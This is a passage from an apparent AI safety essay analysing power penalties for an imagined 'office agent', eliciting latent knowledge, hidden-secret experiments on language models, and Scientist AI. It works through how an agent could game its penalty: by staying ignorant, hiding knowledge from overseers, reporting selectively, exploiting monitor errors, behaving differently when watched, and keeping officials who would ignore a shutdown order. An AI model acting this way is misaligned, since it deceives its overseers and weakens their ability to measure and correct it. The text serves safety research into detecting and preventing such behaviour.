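Power possessed is what the agent could achieve if it knew which situation it was in and could choose the best request for it. Power known is what it can achieve by choosing a single request for all situations. With one request and no information, the office agent possesses a power of 1 but knows how to use only 0.5. Its actual results can differ from both figures, because its model may be wrong or its habits may reflect more information than its plans do.

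| Situation | Power in the penalty | What the agent can achieve in practice |
|---|---|---|
| One request, loyal official unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One step needed to find out | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Discovery made impossible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crude model, time to ask both | 0.19 | 1 |
| Habit of asking A, penalty model not updated | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The reply holds in the first three rows, where the agent can use only the power that is measured, although in the third the agent gets its low penalty at the expense of other people's information. The reply fails in the last two rows, and also when people act for the agent without being asked.

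Designers could avoid these failures by penalizing the power an agent possesses, but a measure of that power may count actions the agent would never find. Turner gives the example of a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Some strange sequence of twitches might incapacitate everyone watching, since human brains are not secure systems, so a measure that assumes the best possible action would rate the person as powerful. Turner prefers to measure how well a particular learning algorithm would do, given the person's history of observations and a goal. This excludes the twitches because the algorithm would never find them. Ben Pace, another participant, asked how to tell which solutions an agent could find. Turner suggested limiting the agent's data or the length of its search, and said he had no clean answer yet.

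Loyal officials are much easier to find than a disabling twitch. If designers give the agent a better world model, or a colleague mentions that A will sign anything, the agent's usable power doubles at once. A penalty on known power would not have included that increase beforehand unless the agent expected the news.

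## Can hidden knowledge about loyal people be read out of the agent?

An agent has hidden knowledge if it has learned from experience to ask the loyal official while its penalty model still treats both officials alike. An overseer who could extract that knowledge could add the missing power to the penalty. Researchers call this kind of extraction eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the AI safety organization Alignment Research Center.

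### What the agent knows and what the penalty counts

Elicitation can correct the penalty only if the agent knows something that the penalty model leaves out. In the office, where the agent can make one request and exactly one of two officials is loyal, there are three possibilities:

| Does the agent know who is loyal? | Agent's chance of a signature | Chance in the penalty model |
|---|---|---|
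| Yes, and the penalty model registers it | 1 | 1 |
| Yes, but the penalty model does not register it | 1 | 0.5 |
| No | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Elicitation can help only in the middle row, where the agent knows who is loyal but the penalty model does not reflect that knowledge. If the model does reflect it, the penalty is already right. An agent that does not know who is loyal cannot reveal it, even by answering honestly. This happens when the agent avoided finding out, destroyed the records or has a supporter it has never heard of.

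The penalty is λ/2 in both of the last two rows, so the overseer cannot tell from its size whether the agent knows more. Training that pushes down a penalized prediction could lead to either row. It may hide the knowledge, so that other parts of the agent still carry and use the information, or it may make the agent ignorant by removing the information everywhere.

### A reporter for a model's knowledge

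Christiano and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes the view from a camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would also look good if someone swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

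To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in situations they cannot judge.

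Training might produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's internal state and expresses it in human terms. A human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Wherever people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and so get the same score in training. They differ only in cases where people would be fooled, and those are the cases in which an overseer most needs the reporter.

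In a footnote, Naiff and Goel connect this problem to impact penalties. Designers who gradually weaken a penalty until the agent becomes useful have to judge whether the agent's behavior is still safe. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent may foresee long-term effects that its designers do not, so the designers would want to know what it knows.

### "Would official A do this if you asked?"

Suppose designers add a reporter to the office agent and train it to answer this question for many officials and requests. The overseer supplies the correct answers from records of what officials did when the agent asked them for something.

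| Request to official A | What the overseer believes | What the agent's model predicts | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a routine form | A will comply | A will comply | Yes | Yes |
| Backdate a contract | A will refuse | A will refuse | No | No |
| Ignore an order from the minister | A will refuse | A will comply | Yes | No |

If all the training questions are like the first two, both reporters get a perfect score. On the third question, a penalty based on the simulator's answer would not count A's willingness to disobey the minister for the agent.

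Mistakes by the overseer make training more likely to produce the simulator. Suppose the overseer labels 1,000 questions and wrongly marks 20 as refusals when the agent's model correctly predicts compliance. The translator's answers differ from those 20 labels, while the simulator's answers match all 1,000, so training favors the simulator.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about agents that choose optimally, as judged by the evaluator's feedback, however the environment shifts. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent can learn their pattern, every such agent is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a simulator, as long as nothing in the training favors one capable agent over another.

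The second theorem proves only a possibility, without estimating its likelihood, and it covers only training that judges agents by their behavior. Designers who can inspect the agent's internal state, or whose training method happens to favor honest reporters, might do better. More encouragingly, Friedl and colleagues also prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to guess correctly, the honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers can therefore encourage honesty wherever someone can check the answers.

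Even an honest reporter could make the penalty too low if it gives only yes-or-no answers. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it states what the agent considers most probable. Suppose the agent thinks each of ten officials would comply with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The honest answer for each official is no, but the probability that at least one would comply is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%. A penalty based on the number of yes answers would be zero, even though the agent is almost certain to find help. The overseer therefore needs the agent's probabilities as well as its best guesses.

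### Ways to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. One player proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other describes a plausible case in which it would fail. One case is enough to defeat the proposal. They chose this demanding standard because they want a method that would still work for AI systems far more capable than people. A proposal that loses the game might still work well enough on the systems that designers actually build.

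One proposal is to take the training labels from someone who knows more than the evaluator. In the vault, a person could operate the machinery, try to fool the people watching, and then reveal what really happened. In the office, an official could obey the agent for a week under a secret agreement with one member of the overseer's staff. That staff member would know the right answers, and a reporter that imitated the rest of the staff would get them wrong. A simulated office provides correct labels with less effort, because its designers decide who is loyal.

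A reporter might pass this test by reasoning like an unusually thorough person. It would consider the possibility of secret agreements and look for signs of them, using only concepts that people have. It would still fail to report what the agent knows if the agent recognized loyal officials by a pattern for which people have no concept.

Another proposal is to favor simple reporters, but this may fail when the predictor is large enough. A translator can be simpler than a human simulator because it only has to define a few human concepts in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to model how people reason about everything relevant to a question. But translation becomes more complicated as the predictor grows larger and less like a human's understanding of the world. The simulator doesn't become more complicated in this way, so it may end up simpler than the translator.

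A consistency check seems well suited to loyalty. The overseer could ask about two officials who have treated the agent almost identically, but only one of whom left written records. If the reporter calls only that official loyal, it may be tracking what the overseer could find out. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing such inconsistencies. They hope answering honestly might become easier than inventing stories that fit together across many cases, but they also describe how a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its stories consistent.

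The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the evidence. In the office, it might call some officials whose loyalty is unclear loyal and others disloyal, regardless of which ones the agent expects to comply.

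### Loyalty without a variable for it

A translator can report a fact only if the predictor represents it in some form. The location of a diamond is a fairly easy case. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator can search for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the ELK work, describes the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

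Loyalty may be much harder to find in the agent's model. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about "memes and sociology" that never refer to individuals' preferences or beliefs. An office agent's model might similarly predict which documents will come back signed without any variable for an official's disposition.

The information could instead be spread over many predictions. For example, the model might predict that A will sign a certain document

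- 10% of the time if nobody asks;
- 95% of the time if the agent asks;
- 85% of the time if the agent asks and the minister has forbidden it.

Each of these is an ordinary prediction about a document. A's loyalty shows up in the differences between them. A request from the agent changes the prediction a lot, and an order from the minister reverses little of that change. It may take hundreds of such predictions to cover everything the agent could ask of A, and the model may compute them only when a decision depends on them.

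An overseer who can run the agent's world model may also be able to avoid this problem, without finding a variable for loyalty, by comparing the results the model predicts for the actions "ask A" and "do nothing". This requires no reporter if the agent will observe the result, such as a signed document. If A's favor would be invisible to the agent, such as quietly delaying an inspection, the predicted observations might not reveal it, and the overseer would again need a reporter that answers honestly about events the agent does not observe.

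If designers compute the penalty from such comparisons, the penalty already covers whatever the comparisons reveal. Any hidden knowledge would then have to be outside the world model, for example in the agent's habits.

Friedl and colleagues' framework does not resolve this difficulty. They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and they limit questions to the values of those variables. "Would A do this if you asked?" is a question about the effect of an action. It would fit their framework only if both sides had a variable for how A would respond to a request.

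### What successful behavior reveals

An agent's choices are also evidence of what it knows, and using them requires neither an honest reporter nor a variable for loyalty. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which keeps performing well when its environment changes must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model describes both what usually happens together and what would happen if someone intervened to change part of the world.

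Let σ be a known change to the environment, such as making A disloyal, and let π_σ be the way the agent acts after that change. The agent's regret is the amount of expected utility U it loses compared with the best possible way of acting, π*_σ. The theorem requires the regret to be at most δ for every change in a large set:

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

One can then reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. For small δ, the largest error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. If the agent always acts optimally, the reconstruction is exact.

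The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Here is how that could work in the office. The agent can ask A for a signature worth 1, or it can follow a slow official procedure that is certain to bring 0.6. An overseer sets up a simulation in which A is loyal with probability α, and tells the agent what α is. If A is disloyal he always refuses, and if he is loyal he complies with some probability c, which the overseer wants to learn from the agent. Asking A is worth α · c, so an agent that acts optimally will ask when α · c exceeds 0.6. If it starts to ask at α = 2/3, then

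c = 0.6 / (2/3) = 0.9

The agent acts as though a loyal official complies 90% of the time, and the overseer has learned this without asking it anything.

The calculation works only if the overseer knows how much the agent values each result. If a signature is really worth 1.2 to the agent and it expects compliance 75% of the time, it will also switch at 2/3, because 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that recovering both an agent's goal and its model from behavior is impossible, even in principle, without further assumptions. An own-power penalty makes this harder, because the agent may pass up a signature to lower its penalty, and an overseer who considers only the task will misread that choice.

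The theorem also requires that someone tell the agent which change has occurred. The changes must include interventions on every variable in the environment and random mixtures of those interventions, and the best action must depend on the state of the environment. The result holds for "almost all" environments, excluding rare ones in which effects cancel exactly. Unless the agent acts perfectly, the reconstruction may miss weak causal relations. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each far simpler than a ministry, with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables.

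The most important restriction for loyalty is that the reconstructed model includes only variables that influence the agent's utility. If an official would disobey his minister for the agent but has nothing to do with its task, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing about him. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent knows who such people are.

The original theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment on which its utility depends. A single request fits this assumption if we treat A's willingness to comply as already settled when the agent chooses whom to ask, but the assumption fails when the agent gradually wins A over. Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to such cases, and Friedl and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan that makes this extension.

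According to Levine, a companion paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows how to use the behavior of an agent that pursues goals in several steps to estimate how likely it thinks each outcome of an action is. The error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals that chain together n smaller ones, so quadrupling the number of smaller goals halves the error. The paper also proves that an agent that looks only one step ahead can act optimally without learning these probabilities. An office agent trained to collect immediate rewards might therefore handle its requests well but know little about what they would eventually lead people to do.

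None of these results locates the knowledge inside the agent. Levine stresses that an observer can extract the causal model from competent behavior, but that the theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does at all. Richens and Everitt suggest that researchers could develop efficient algorithms for extracting such models from capable agents. Those algorithms wouldn't need an honest reporter, but the overseer would have to observe the agent's choices under a great many changes.

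### A test that reassigns loyalty

An overseer who only wants to know whether the agent recognizes loyal officials can use a simpler test based on the same idea. The overseer simulates the office many times, tossing a coin before each run to decide whether A or B is loyal. The simulation gives the agent the kind of evidence it would have in the real office, such as past messages and how quickly each official replies. The overseer then counts how often the agent sends its first request to the loyal official.

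Let r₁ be the probability that the agent asks A when A is loyal, and r₂ the probability that it asks A when B is loyal. The expected share of requests that go to the loyal official is

½ · r₁ + ½ · (1 − r₂) = ½ + ½ · (r₁ − r₂)

If the agent's choice has nothing to do with loyalty, r₁ equals r₂ and the share is exactly one half. This holds even if the agent strongly prefers A for some other reason, such as because he is at the top of the staff list. If the share is reliably above one half, information about loyalty must be affecting the agent's choice. An agent that asks A 90% of the time when A is loyal and 50% of the time when B is loyal will find the loyal official in 70% of runs.

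In 100 runs, an agent that chose without regard to loyalty would get 60 or more right about 3% of the time and 55 or more right about 18% of the time, so a small advantage would take many more runs to detect. The overseer should count only the first request in each run, because an agent that has just received a refusal from A can work out that B is loyal. A second set of runs without the evidence about loyalty would also be useful. If the agent still does better than chance, something else in the simulation is unintentionally revealing who is loyal.

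The overseer can use this result to test the penalty by giving the penalty model the same evidence. Suppose the agent finds the loyal official in 80% of runs. If the penalty model also predicts an 80% chance of success, its estimate reflects what the agent knows. If it predicts 50%, the agent has hidden knowledge worth at least 0.3 in attainable utility. The agent might be using a cue as simple as the speed of replies, without any general concept of loyalty, but that would still get it the signature.

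A result near 50% is harder to interpret. The agent may not know who is loyal, or it may know but have no reason to act on the knowledge, because the signature is worth too little or the penalty discourages the request. The overseer can make the second explanation less likely by switching off the penalty and making the signature valuable. The simulation might also lack the signs the agent uses to recognize loyal people in the real office, or the agent might behave differently because it can tell that the office is simulated.

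The test can even miss the habit that made elicitation seem necessary. An agent that has learned to ask A 95% of the time will do so whoever is loyal in the simulation. It therefore finds the loyal official in only half the runs, although it nearly always succeeds in the real office, where A is loyal. To detect the habit, the overseer has to reassign loyalty before training instead of before each run. Copies of the agent would then mostly ask whichever official was loyal during their training. This takes more work, because each copy has to be trained separately.

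Success or failure with two officials and one signature is also weak evidence about other kinds of loyalty. An agent that cannot tell official A from official B may still know that official C would ignore a shutdown order. The overseer would have to think of that possibility and simulate it.

### Experiments on hidden knowledge in language models

Language models often carry information that does not appear in their answers. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes how Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models in 2023 to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as whenever the name Bob appeared. They then used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and often found knowledge in the middle layers that did not depend on the model's final answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews this and other research and concludes that relevant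 knowledge is often present in a model before its outputs reliably express it.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the office agent's situation. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, they trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. In one setting, the information was the user's gender. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on 500 questions whose best answer depended on gender, such as questions about health guidelines. The training answers always suited one gender but never stated it, so the model had to infer it. Other examples taught the model to deny knowing the user's gender.

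A smaller model, the auditor, then had one guess at the user's gender, which it would get right half the time by chance. The most effective techniques used only text. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In another, they had the model continue the conversation as the user, where its training to keep the secret might not apply. With these techniques, the auditor guessed correctly more than 90% of the time. It did equally well in a second setting, in which a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to reveal.

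In a third setting, the model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. All the techniques were largely ineffective when the researchers asked for the word directly, but some combinations, such as asking for it in another language, worked notably better.

Cywiński and colleagues also tried to read the secrets from the models' internal activity. One method converts activity in the middle layers into the words it most resembles, and another breaks it into features people can interpret. Both generally improved the auditor's guesses, but less than the best text techniques did. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its internal activity when it refuses. By the same reasoning, an overseer would do better to inspect the office agent while it decides whom to ask than while it answers a question about loyalty.

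The study also shows how easily an experiment can make a readout look better than it is. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained two of the three sets of models on too little unrelated text. This left traces of the secret throughout the models' activity and made the internal methods look unrealistically effective on the secret word. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much ordinary conversation as secret-related material.

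Success rates above 90% are encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. Each secret was a simple fact or instruction, and the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. The models learned their secrets in a single round of training, and the researchers warn that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through a model. This is a particular concern for loyalty, which may exist only as a pattern across many predictions. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) argues more generally that the models researchers have built to test elicitation don't adequately represent the real problem.

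In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress toward solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) or understand clearly why it is hard. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a design from June 2026, tries to train the model to separate facts, such as that A would comply, from what a person would say about them. Questions about facts should then draw on what the model believes, but only as far as it can put those beliefs into words, and the paper describes ELK as "not fully resolved". An agent's habit of writing to A might never be put into words, so such questions might not reveal it.

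If designers include a readout of the agent's knowledge in its penalty, training can make the readout less reliable. An overseer could instead exclude the readout from training and check it against the reassignment test. If the agent finds the loyal official in 80% of simulated runs while the readout still shows A and B as equally likely to comply, the readout has missed some of what the agent knows. This check isn't possible for loyalty the agent has never had occasion to use, because there is no behavior to compare with the readout.

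## Does it help to compute the penalty in a model the agent does not own?

A readout of the agent's knowledge still depends on the agent. Designers could instead compute the penalty in an independent model, which they train and store separately and which the agent's training does not adjust. The agent could then no longer lower its penalty by keeping its own world model crude. But it could still gain by keeping the independent model uninformed, and it may give up much less by doing so.

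### From ignorance to secrecy

In the earlier office example, one of officials A and B is loyal, and the agent has time for one request. A signature is worth 2, and the penalty is λ times the estimated chance of getting it. If λ is 1 and the same model is used for both planning and the penalty, staying ignorant lowers the penalty by 0.5 but lowers the expected value of the signature by 1, so the agent does better to find out which official is loyal.

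An independent model can contain different information from what the agent has. In this table, the model rates the agent as if the agent had the model's information.

| Who knows which official is loyal | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the penalty model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the agent | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent gets 1 more by knowing who is loyal, whatever information the penalty model has, so it no longer has a reason to stay ignorant. But it now has a reason to keep what it learns secret. Its total is 2 − λ/2 if only the agent knows who is loyal, and 2 − λ if the penalty model has that information too. Secrecy is therefore better for the agent at any λ above zero, unless it has some other drawback, whereas ignorance in a shared model is better only when λ is above 2. Everitt and colleagues note a similar effect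 in reward tampering, where giving the agent and its reward function separate observations strengthens the net incentive to tamper.

For an overseer worried about what the agent can do, an agent that keeps a secret seems worse than one that stays ignorant under a heavy penalty. The ignorant agent gets the signature half the time, and the penalty counts exactly that much power. The agent with the secret gets the signature every time, but the penalty counts only half that power.

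If the penalty model learns about the officials only from the agent's weekly reports, the agent can hide A's willingness without lying, by leaving it out. The agent doesn't need to understand why this helps. Its total is 1 when a report mentions A's willingness and 1.5 when it doesn't, so training will make reports that mention it rarer.

Hiding takes more work if the model receives a copy of every message by default. Suppose the effort of hiding reduces the agent's reward by c, and with probability d someone discovers it and subtracts a fine F. The agent then gains from secrecy only if λ/2 exceeds c + d · F. At λ = 1, with c = 0 and a 10% chance of discovery, the fine must be at least 5 to remove the gain, which is two and a half times the value of the signature.

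The power measure also matters. If the penalty depends only on the expected number of loyal officials, the agent gains nothing by hiding which one is loyal, but it can still gain by choosing what to report. Suppose official C is loyal with probability 0.5, and the agent reports his refusals but never his compliance. If the model keeps its estimate at 0.5 when it receives no report, the estimate averages 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, half the true figure.

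### Frozen and separately trained predictors

The simplest independent model is a frozen one. Designers train it on records from before the agent starts work and then stop, much as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife. Neither the penalty's gradient nor anything the agent does can change the model after that. But the model also can't learn about new loyalties. If C used to grant 30% of the agent's requests and grants 90% after a year of favors, the penalty still reflects 30%.

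A frozen model also has fixed errors, which the agent can find by trial. Suppose the agent could win over any one of five officials, each of whom would then comply 80% of the time. The model is right on average, but for each official it independently predicts either 60% or 100%, with equal probability. The chance that it predicts 60% for at least one of them is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. An agent that tries all five and keeps the one with the lowest penalty will therefore nearly always choose an official whose compliance the model underestimates, even if the model is unbiased across the whole ministry.

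Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe the general problem in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. When one AI system maximizes a score that another assigns, it can exploit the second system's weaknesses. They hope that better robustness will eventually make this so difficult that the first system has to pursue the real objective.

Designers could keep the model separate but retrain it every month on new records, adjusting it only to reduce its prediction errors. It would then reflect C's change of heart, and an error the agent relied on one month might be gone the next. But the agent would regain some influence over the model, because its own behavior produces many of the new records.

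The agent must also be unable to tamper with either kind of model. Everitt and colleagues consider isolating or encrypting the process that computes the reward, but they do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. They would rather remove the agent's reason to tamper.

### Overseers and dedicated estimators

A human overseer could judge how much power the agent has. No gradient can pass into a person's head, and the overseer can question officials in private, notice things that no record contains, and use whatever elicitation reveals. But the agent's training would still reward anything that lowers the overseer's estimate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* makes a similar objection to training on human feedback, which rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluator's preferences. Under a penalty on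 judged power, an agent could learn to write "C signed after receiving the file" when C never opened it, which is true but makes C look more independent than he is. People are also too slow to judge every action of an agent that sends thousands of messages a day.

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that other AI models could evaluate the power of the agents around them, identify those that are gaining more than they need, and apply a penalty directly. Other models could predict, before an agent starts a task, what types of power it will require and how much. Hendrycks and Mazeika present this as a direction for research and do not say who would train these models or on what data. They also mention the alternative of building agents that are themselves averse to power.

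If designers could predict how much power a task requires, they could penalize only the excess. An agent that needs an attainable utility of 0.6 and is estimated to have 0.9 would be penalized 0.3λ. But the agent could then cheat not only by hiding a third of its power, but also by making the estimator predict that the task requires 0.9. Either would remove the penalty.

Several estimators may do better than one. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so an estimator that detects a loyal official 90% of the time has one. If three such estimators make independent errors and any one can trigger the penalty, all three miss the official 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time, which gives three nines. But if all three rely on the same reports from the agent, they will tend to miss the same official, and the second and third will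 add little.

Watching the agent more closely may not help if it can detect when it is being watched. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that Volkswagen programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring. An agent could likewise make ordinary requests in channels the estimators can see and ask for favors elsewhere.

### Scientist AI

An estimator capable enough to understand a ministry might develop goals of its own. In 2025, Bengio and co-authors proposed a design called Scientist AI that is meant to prevent this. Its core is a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing the design, explains that the Predictor is never trained to act in the world or play a conversational role.

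*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires developers to train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and adjust it only to explain what the dataset contains. They may not reward it for what happens after someone uses its predictions, or choose between saved versions by how well they performed in use. They can add new observations only by assembling a larger dataset for a later training run. Bengio and his co-authors call this consequence-invariant training. With this method, no penalty or reward pushes the Predictor's estimate of an agent's power up or down.

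The paper also gives a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most 1 in 10,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small but does not measure them.

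In this argument, "dangerous" covers only harms that would require the Predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way, over many questions or by a large amount. It excludes honest mistakes from a lack of data and questions designed to mislead the Predictor. A wrong estimate of C's loyalty would usually be an honest mistake. But an agent under a penalty can look for such mistakes and build its plans around them, as in the example of the five officials. The coordination that the paper expects to be rare in the Predictor could then come from the agent.

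LawZero intends the Predictor to serve first as a guardrail, which blocks actions instead of subtracting from a reward. Before an agent acts, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without the action. Suppose a shutdown order has a 1% chance of failing if the agent does nothing and a 5% chance if the agent first writes to official C. The log-odds differ by about 1.65, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the message. If the Predictor has no evidence of C's loyalty, it might estimate 1.2% instead of 5%. The difference is then about 0.18, and the guardrail would allow the message.

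This comparison misses power that the agent already has. If C would ignore the shutdown order whether or not the agent writes to him, the message changes nothing, and the guardrail allows it. Penalties on changes in attainable utility also miss this power. To account for it, an overseer could query the Predictor for the probability that C obeys the order and for how that probability would change if the agent asked him not to, then use the results in a penalty on the level of power.

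Such answers can change the facts they describe, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose the overseer restricts the agent whenever officials are predicted to grant more than 50% of its requests. Officials grant 20% with the restrictions and 90% without them, so no prediction can come true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has the Predictor treat the release of a prediction as an action whose effects it can forecast, and leaves the choice of what to release to separate code with explicit rules. If no prediction would be consistent with its own effects, the code can choose one that comes close. In this example, that is a prediction just above 50%, which is off by about 30 percentage points.

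The Predictor may also contain information that it cannot express. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, although its answers may leave out some of that information. This matters for a penalty because a 50% estimate of C's loyalty could mean either that the evidence is balanced or that the system has relevant information it cannot put into words.

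In autumn 2026, Scientist AI was still in development. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that converts raw text into a dataset but gives no finished algorithm for it. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an excerpt from a book favorable to the project, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The online essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives practical and theoretical reasons to doubt that the method will work, and argues that even a successful version would have the same alignment failures as AI agents. Even supporters don't expect the Predictor to be enough by itself. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining it with independent verification and operational controls.

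### Estimates the agent cannot influence

Everitt and colleagues change what the agent maximizes, rather than moving the reward function away from the agent, so that it gains nothing by influencing what the reward function learns. They illustrate this with a gridworld containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The agent can correct the reward function by walking over the user's square, or set the rewards itself by walking over two other squares. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

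In the approach Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the reward depends on what the user wants, and anything the user says is only evidence of that. If an agent that learns this way knows the user's correction is trustworthy, it goes straight to the user's square to find out what to collect. They conclude that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the user's data is to make it more informative.

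They did not apply this to power, but the extension is fairly direct. Let θ stand for the facts about who is loyal, D for the answers officials give to an overseer's questionnaire, and N for a number of loyal officials. The two possible objectives are

R − λ · N(D), if the penalty uses the overseer's count from the questionnaire;

R − λ · N(θ), if the penalty uses the true number.

Suppose an answer in the mail would raise the overseer's count from 1 to 2. Under the first objective, the agent reduces its penalty by λ if it intercepts the answer. Under the second, intercepting it does not change the penalty, because the official is loyal whether or not his answer arrives. Direct learning would thus remove the motives for both secrecy and ignorance, provided N is a plain count. If the penalty instead measured what the agent knows how to achieve, it would again depend on the agent's information.

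The result rests on three assumptions, two of which can fail when the data is about loyalty. The first is that the reward does not depend on the data itself, and the second objective satisfies this assumption. The second is that the data affects the world only through the agent's own choices. This fails if the overseer reads the questionnaire and transfers loyal officials to another department, because the agent could then keep useful helpers by intercepting their answers. So the agent can regain a motive for secrecy if the overseer uses the evidence for anything besides the penalty. The third is that the data reveals nothing about how the world will respond to the agent. Knowing who is loyal does reveal this, so the agent would also want the questionnaire to be informative for its own purposes. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent may seek information in undesirable ways, such as by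 interrogating people forcefully.

Direct learning also needs a rule for interpreting the evidence. Nobody observes θ, so the agent cannot learn this rule from experience and designers have to write it. Suppose they assume that 90% of loyal officials admit their loyalty in the questionnaire and that 10% of disloyal ones falsely claim to be loyal. If C answers no, the estimated chance that C is loyal falls from 50% to 10%. But if only 30% of loyal officials would admit their loyalty, the correct estimate is about 44%.

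The other method avoids this problem by using the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the reward function to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. In the office, the safe policy might be to forward all correspondence to the overseer and ask for nothing. If the overseer would then have estimated the agent's power at 1, the penalty is λ, even if the agent deletes the letters and the overseer actually estimates its power at only 0.5.

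Everitt and colleagues point out that this counterfactual method can also lead the agent to ignore a real correction if it would not have happened under the safe policy. For example, an overseer might learn of C's loyalty only because C did the agent a favor that the agent would never have requested under the safe policy. Whether the penalty covers loyalty that the agent wins later depends on what is taken from the imagined history. In the original design, the agent takes the scoring rule from that history but applies it to the actual world, so a new supporter counts as long as the rule can be used to identify him. If designers instead took the list of loyal officials from the imagined history, he would be missing from it.

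In both methods, the penalty still depends on the agent's model. In direct learning the agent estimates θ, and in the counterfactual method it predicts what an overseer would have concluded. Training that penalizes these estimates can lower them, as it can any other prediction. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either method with an agent that ignores future changes to its learning process, so that it has no reason to stop the overseer from replacing a process that works badly.

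### When the agent understands people better

An agent that writes to officials all day may learn to recognize loyalty that an independent model cannot detect. If the agent finds a loyal official 80% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the penalty is too low by 0.2λ. The arguments here and in the next two parts come from reasoning rather than experiments.

Designers could copy the agent's world model before any training with the penalty, then train the copy only to predict accurately. The copy would start with the same understanding of people as the agent's model, but also the same blind spots. Designers could also give it evidence that the agent lacks, such as private interviews and personnel files.

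The model may need less knowledge than the agent does, because it can measure the agent's power from results without identifying whom the agent has to ask to use it. If officials grant 95 of the agent's 100 requests and only 50 of 100 similar requests from others, the agent has unusual influence, even if nobody can explain how it chooses whom to write to. This method works for power that the agent exercises often, but it can't measure loyalty that nobody has tested.

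### When the agent supplies the evidence

An agent that handles the ministry's correspondence may also be the main source of records about it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires that nobody select the training observations adversarially. An agent that decides which letters to forward, and gets a lower penalty when it leaves some out, has a motive to violate this requirement. The paper notes that its training doesn't reward the Predictor for manipulating future data, but this doesn't cover a separate agent whose penalty depends on the Predictor.

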